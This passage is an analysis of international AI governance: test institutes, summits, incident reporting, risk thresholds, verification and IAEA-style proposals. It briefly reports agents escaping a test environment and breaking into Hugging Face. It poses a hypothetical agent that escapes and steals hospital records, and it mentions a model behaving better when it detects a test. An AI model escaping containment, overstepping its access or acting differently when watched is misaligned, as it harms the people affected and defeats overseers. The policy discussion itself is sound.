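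HUDERIA is closer to a usable standard than the convention is. An official could start work with it, although its broad steps leave so much to judgement that two teams could reach different conclusions about the same algorithm. Its link to the convention also gives it a possible route to influence that GPAI's guides lack.

### The network of AI institutes

National institutes that test AI models come closest to setting technical standards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network has no treaty and cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

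The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, as its British and American members did earlier. The UK's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

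The new name reflects a narrower purpose, and the American government's dislike of the term "AI safety" probably contributed to the change. But the change may have brought the network closer to setting standards, because governments that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on how to measure it.

### What the institutes tested

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, a pilot in late 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model adds claims that are not in the document it is supposed to use.

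The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Participants tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm, and the AI model's judgements sometimes differed from the human ones. The participants concluded that testers needed translations suited to local culture and clearer instructions for the human judges.

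In its third exercise, announced in July 2025, the network moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants were mainly interested in how to run such tests, because small choices can change an agent's score. For example, an agent that gets ten attempts at a hacking task will probably do better than one that gets a single attempt, even if both use the same model.

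### Whether shared tests are standards

The institutes needed to agree on marking because the same answers can produce different scores. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests in Kiswahili. It refuses 80, helps fully with 8, and answers the other 12 with a warning followed by some useful details. An institute that counts those 12 as safe reports a score of 92%, while one that counts them as unsafe reports 80%. A buyer might think the first institute had tested a better model.

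If the institutes published a rule for marking the 12 answers and used it each time they ran the test, it would be a technical standard, whatever they called it. The joint exercises had not gone that far. Their reports mostly describe what went wrong and recommend better practice, which is closer to advice.

Turning the tests into fixed standards too early could also make them less useful. Developers can train a model on published questions, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. Agents are also changing quickly, and a procedure from early 2025 may not suit those of late 2026. The institutes could standardise the parts that go out of date slowly, such as how to report the number of attempts, and keep the questions secret or replace them regularly.

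Like GPAI's guidance, the network's tests would have a weak claim to be international standards under trade law unless members took them to ISO. The ISO process would take longer, but countries outside the network, such as China, would have a vote and might notice mistakes that a group of friendly institutes had missed.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits have no founding text, permanent members or staff of their own. Each host decides whom to invite and what to emphasise. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments there also backed a research review, chaired by Bengio, that became the International AI Safety Report.

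At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made the most specific promise of the summit series. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025.

Parts of this promise have since entered law. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. The summit was not the only cause, since Anthropic had published its own policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley meeting. But the Seoul commitments turned a practice of a few companies into an expectation for many, and legislators could then argue that they were asking for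 little more than the industry had already promised. However, each company had set its own thresholds, so the frameworks were hard to compare.

Later summits drew more governments and paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 focused on access to AI, skills and economic growth. India counted 88 endorsements on 21 February. Published totals differ, partly because India's count includes international organisations as well as countries, and partly because governments could endorse the declaration later.

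The United States endorsed the declaration in the same week that Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration is voluntary. One initiative it mentions, a "Trusted AI Commons", would collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practices for anyone to use. The commons could spread standards that others have written, but a government can endorse the declaration without using any of them.

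The four declarations are a poor guide to how much governments agree. The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the New Delhi declaration contained less about the most dangerous systems.

### Which mandates go with usable standards

The most usable texts from these bodies are HUDERIA, the institutes' test methods and the Seoul commitments. GPAI's incident format is similarly usable. An official or a developer could act on any of the four without first having to work out what it meant, although none is a finished technical standard of the kind that ISO publishes.

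Neither legal force nor decision-making rules explain the difference. The Council of Europe has a treaty and the institutes have only a mission statement, yet both produced practical methods, and the Council's method is voluntary. GPAI needs the consent of 46 countries to make decisions, while the companies in Seoul each made their own promise.

A narrow task seems to matter more. Each of the four texts had to answer a fairly specific question, such as what to record about an incident or how to test a model in Telugu. People who would use the answer helped write each text or worked closely with those who did. The UN Dialogue has two days a year to discuss seven broad subjects. The UN panel has the expertise to write a good testing guide, but its mandate stops it from recommending one.

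Membership may also affect how precise a body's output is, though the evidence is less clear. The institutes' network is small and its founders were mostly allies, whereas the UN Dialogue and the New Delhi declaration involve far more governments and have produced nothing as precise. But GPAI agreed on its incident format with more than 40 members, so a large body can write a specification if the subject is uncontroversial enough.

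This comparison cannot prove that any of these features causes a body to produce standards, because it covers only a handful of cases and they influenced one another. The institutes grew out of the summits, and the Council of Europe borrowed the OECD's definition of AI. Funding may matter as much as the mandate. The UK gave the team that became its institute an initial £100 million, while the UN panel has to rely on existing budgets and donations. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because governments may give narrow technical tasks to groups that already agree.

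An even bigger problem is that most of these efforts began in November 2023 or later, and WAICO has barely begun. The Financial Action Task Force took ten years to publish its first blacklist, so an assessment after three years would have missed the main source of its power.

How much a broad mandate and a large membership hinder agreement will become clearer in the next year or two. They are less of an obstacle than they now appear if the UN's co-chairs persuade governments to agree on something specific in 2027, or if WAICO's varied members adopt a common technical specification.

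## Which AI safety tasks need more than a forum

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions several other cases that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Governments, scientists and some of the developers then called for stronger international cooperation, though much of what they wanted does not require a stronger intergovernmental body.

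Most proposals involve five tasks: assessing the science, agreeing on how to evaluate models, reporting incidents, setting risk thresholds, and verifying and enforcing rules. The authority they require rises roughly in that order.

### Shared scientific assessment

A mandate to advise is enough for a body that assesses the science, because its job is to find credible experts, let them review the evidence and publish their conclusions. The UN scientific panel cannot tell governments what to do, but its preliminary report of July 2026 stressed the urgent need for guardrails, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The panel can also work quickly. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, it had published a brief on how the agents broke into Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the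 General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Voluntary cooperation fails when companies hold the evidence. Finlay (2026) points out in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that most AI research and development happens behind closed doors. A developer might discover that its newest model behaves better when it detects a test, and the panel would find out only if the developer chose to disclose it. Only a national law could oblige the developer to answer the panel's questions.

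Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety discussions at the UN's Global Dialogue. In their article, they complain that scientists and diplomats work separately, and they want a formal channel from the panel to the negotiators before May 2027. Governments could create one by changing the Dialogue's procedures, without giving the panel or the Dialogue more power.

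### Common methods for evaluating models

To make test results comparable, a body has to decide which tasks to set, under what conditions, and how to mark the answers. A technical group can do this if it can adopt shared specifications, and the network of national AI institutes has already run joint tests without a treaty. Nobody has to force regulators or large customers to use a good method, because they already want comparable results.

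The latest promise to do this work came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, all of which a forum could organise.

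Access to the models is harder to arrange. Even with a good method for measuring hacking skills, a tester still needs the model, preferably before its release and without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The Paris signatories promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that refuses to let outsiders test its unreleased models could therefore continue to refuse and still claim to be keeping its promise.

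### Incident reporting: the definition and the form

The OECD and GPAI have made more progress on incident reporting than on the other four tasks. A complete system needs a common definition, a form, a channel for confidential reports, a duty to report and a penalty for failing to do so.

Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment and copies patient records from a hospital's server, and engineers stop it six hours later. Under the OECD's definitions, this is an AI incident because it violates the patients' right to privacy. If the engineers had stopped the agent at the hospital's login page, the event would have been a hazard. The OECD also has a category for serious incidents, such as those that kill people or cause lasting disruption to critical infrastructure.

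The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. This makes the definitions easier to accept but the resulting figures harder to compare. If Japan counted hazards and Canada did not, Japan could appear to have far more trouble with AI only because its officials were more thorough.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents, more than two years after the OECD published one. This suggests that the OECD's definition is still not in common use. A forum can write a definition and persuade its members to use it, but has much less influence over governments that did not help write it, such as China's.

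GPAI's 29-field format can already serve as the reporting form. People who work for the developer or the organisation using the system can use it to explain what they did to stop or limit the harm, according to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*. In the hospital case, this explanation might be the most valuable part of the report, because other developers could copy whatever stopped the agent.

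The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents by searching news coverage, so it does not need developers to cooperate or people to fill in the form. But it can only find incidents that journalists have heard about. If a developer and a hospital both keep quiet about a theft of patient records, the monitor will miss it, even though a chatbot's embarrassing remark may produce hundreds of articles.

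### Where a forum's powers end

People close to a failure often have good reasons not to report it publicly. An engineer may fear being fired, and a detailed account of a break-in at a hospital could show attackers a weakness that the hospital has not yet fixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Security Council for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new threats.

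American aviation offers a precedent for a confidential reporting channel. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots and other aviation workers, removed their names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence for a violation, but it generally waives this penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Pilots probably trust NASA more because it has no power to punish them.

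The OECD could run a similar service for AI, and its lack of enforcement powers might be an advantage. But the protection that matters most to pilots comes from the regulator. OECD staff could promise to keep an engineer's name secret, but they could not stop an employer from firing the engineer or a prosecutor from bringing charges. The Paris signatories promised whistleblowers confidential channels and freedom from retaliation, and governments would have to guarantee both in national law.

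GPAI can define an incident, design a reporting form and, with some help from governments, receive confidential reports, but as a forum it cannot require developers to submit them.

Without a duty to report incidents, honest companies can look worse than their rivals. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year, but one reports all ten and the other reports two. A hospital choosing between them would think the honest developer had five times as many problems, which would give that developer a reason to report fewer the next year. A reporting duty that applied to both would remove this disadvantage, as long as someone detected the eight hidden incidents.

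The AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models probably covers the theft of the patient records, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also accept deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 contains a similar duty.

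The EU duty does not cover near misses, so the developer would not have to report an agent that got only as far as the login page. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But a duty to report near misses would be hard to enforce, since people outside the company rarely see signs of them.

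*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. If patient records were stolen, for example, the developer would have to report the theft, an engineer could volunteer an account of a similar near miss the week before, and a patient could report finding stolen records online.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that other proposals for incident reporting have different or even conflicting aims. Some conflict is hard to avoid, because a system for learning from mistakes works best when reports are plentiful and nobody fears punishment, while a system for holding companies responsible has to identify them. A forum is much better suited to learning from mistakes.

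The last part is the penalty. Under the AI Act, a developer with a global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the reporting rule. The size of the fine matters less if nobody can discover the breach, so the authority also needs the power to investigate.

The United States and China may exchange some information without any of these institutions. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the main developments of the General Assembly's opening week. Two governments can warn each other directly, and they may be more candid with one rival than with 46 countries. But they can only share what they know, so they still depend on companies to report to them.

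### Agreed risk thresholds

A threshold is the level of capability or danger a model may reach before somebody has to act. An international body would have to choose what to measure, pick a level and say what happens when a model reaches it.

The computing power used in training is the easiest thing to measure. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can check this figure against a developer's records, but it is a poor guide to danger because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with far fewer operations. A threshold based on capability is more relevant. For instance, it might apply to any model that can break into a well-defended network in at least half of its attempts, but testers would then have to agree on what counts as well-defended.

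How strong a mandate a body needs depends on what should happen when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on UN members to explore creating a new institution. One of its jobs would be to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A forum could do this as long as developers or national authorities told it when a model had crossed a threshold.

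A threshold that requires developers to stop is much more demanding. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to move at full speed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). If only Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted a limit, Meta could continue past it and win their customers.

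Bengio told the Security Council that the race was a choice, and said of the companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that no rival forces a company to train its next model, but a company that stops cannot make the others stop. Voluntary restraint by some developers may therefore reduce the danger too little to justify what they give up.

A body that could bind every leading developer through its government would solve this problem, but GPAI's consensus rule makes even a voluntary threshold unlikely. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta still did not sign it.

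### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking a developer's claims against evidence the developer does not control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A company that invites auditors could also send them away when they asked awkward questions. Verification therefore needs a legal right of access, and enforcement needs an authority that can act on the auditors' findings.

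The European Commission has had both for general-purpose models since August 2026, which makes it a useful contrast with GPAI. Suppose the developer in the hospital case reports the theft late and leaves out half the story. GPAI's staff could do nothing about it. The Commission could take these steps:

- Under Article 91, it could demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, if these were not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and ask for access to the source code.
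- Under Article 93, it could tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market.
- Under Article 101, it could fine the developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access.

The developer could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which gives companies some protection against a mistaken or vindictive regulator. Companies would also need this protection from an international agency with similar powers.

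Even the Commission's authority has gaps. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. That could matter a great deal, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether a test counts as real-world when agents escape the test environment. The Commission also cannot stop a company from selling a model in Brazil after withdrawing it from Europe.

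GPAI could not gain these powers by rewriting its terms of reference. The Commission has them because 27 countries had already agreed, through the EU's treaties, to accept common laws and a common court. Few other groups of countries have given an international institution comparable authority over companies.

### What scientists and companies asked for in September

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers' requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), ranged from work that suits a forum to powers only a regulator could exercise.

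Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and assessing their risks, and for fast, accurate incident reporting. A forum could do most of this. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, but he did not propose an authority to judge that evidence.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and asked for a way to verify that states were keeping their commitments. He also suggested a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Starting with narrow agreements is sensible, because a government can accept a ban on AI-designed pathogens without accepting limits on its whole AI industry.

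Bengio wanted a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Stanciuc, he also called for licensing frontier AI. Licensing would require much more than a forum, because an authority would need the power to refuse permission.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, which would help other companies defend themselves after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He was more suspicious of concentrated power than the other speakers and wanted wider use of open-source AI tools.

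Developers kept up the pressure afterwards. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for strict limits, all on the same day. Google DeepMind's plea came about three weeks after its parent company had stayed out of the Paris declaration.

### How governments replied

The day before the Council meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the meeting, Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to global governance and said that concern about control was no reason to pause development. Trump preferred a voluntary code of conduct, which American technology executives had agreed to follow that month.

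China's position left more room for a UN body. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology, and warned against exclusive groups that forced others to take sides. China can easily support UN oversight in principle while American opposition makes a strong body unlikely.

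European governments were more receptive. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so its membership suits this purpose better than GPAI's, but like GPAI, it has no inspectors and cannot enforce what its members agree.

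Two months later, on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres used a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, to call on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year". He said it should have "independent and credible oversight". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the proposed contents, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that lack the means to apply them.

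A forum could provide most of the items on this list, but it could provide independent oversight of advanced models only if developers agreed to it and kept agreeing when the results were bad. Guterres did not say at the summit which institution would provide the oversight or what it could do to a company that refused.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have replied publicly to the one-year deadline. But Guterres had already proposed the same framework at the General Assembly on 22 September, and Trump's speech shortly afterwards was in effect the US answer. An AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

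### An atomic energy agency for AI

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, told the Security Council that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.

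The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare what material they have and where. Inspectors count and measure it, and install seals and cameras to detect tampering. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which decides on any penalty.

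An AI agency could work in much the same way. Governments would declare their large data centres and the most powerful models companies were training there. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the number of chips on site and the records of how developers had used those chips. They could also test finished models against agreed thresholds.

The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. A trained model is a file that someone can copy onto an ordinary storage device and carry out of the building, so counting copies is nearly impossible. The same model can also help people design either vaccines or weapons.

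Supporters reply that inspectors could count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Counting chips works well for new models that need enormous computing power, but less well as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips. It does nothing about models that developers have already published for anyone to download. China told the Security Council that it wanted countries to promote open-source models.

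Another drawback of the nuclear precedent is that the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept the full inspections that apply to other members. An AI agency that gave leading states the same exemption would have no right to inspect many of the developers it most needed to watch. Under the nuclear treaty, other states gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency would need to offer the leading states something in return for accepting inspections, perhaps reassurance that their rivals were also keeping their promises.

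The IAEA's powers also took decades to develop. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement that states could accept or decline. AI is changing too quickly for governments to count on that much time.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI and certify the states that met them. National regulators would still supervise developers, and the organisation would not send inspectors into AI companies.

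Membership would be voluntary, but staying outside could become expensive. Members would ban by law imports of goods that contained AI from uncertified states or relied on it anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. For example, a carmaker that trained its driving software in an uncertified country could not sell the car in a certified one, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its own government for better regulation.

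Trager and colleagues drew on organisations that already oversee states, including the Financial Action Task Force and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to American airports. So foreign governments have a commercial reason to supervise their airlines properly, even though ICAO cannot fine them.

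Certification would require states to give up less sovereignty than inspections by an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, since foreign officials would examine the regulator and not the developer's code. Countries with different legal systems could also take part more easily, because each could meet the standard in its own way. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator. A government might pass an excellent law, win certification and then privately tell officials not to enforce the law against its most profitable company.

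The most serious objection is that the scheme needs the largest AI powers to take part. If the United States refused to seek certification, members would have to ban many of the AI products that their own hospitals, banks and software companies use. The ban would probably hurt members more than it hurt the United States. They might then grant exemptions until little of the ban remained, or certify the United States without close scrutiny.

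A group of large markets could start the scheme without every major power and become harder to ignore as it grew. American developers want to sell in Europe and Japan, and might press Washington to seek certification if they would otherwise lose those customers. Members could also start by restricting a few high-risk products for which they have other suppliers, then extend the restrictions. This makes the scheme more plausible, but probably not enough while Washington opposes global governance of AI and American companies supply so much of the technology. Members would also have to defend the restrictions under trade law, perhaps using its exceptions for health and national security.

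Macron raised a simpler version of the idea in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris declaration, and he wanted to make agreement with its principles a condition of access to markets. This condition would apply directly to companies, so governments would not have to wait for a new organisation to certify anyone. But customs officials and regulators would need to know what counted as a breach, and the declaration's promises to act "where appropriate" would give them little guidance.
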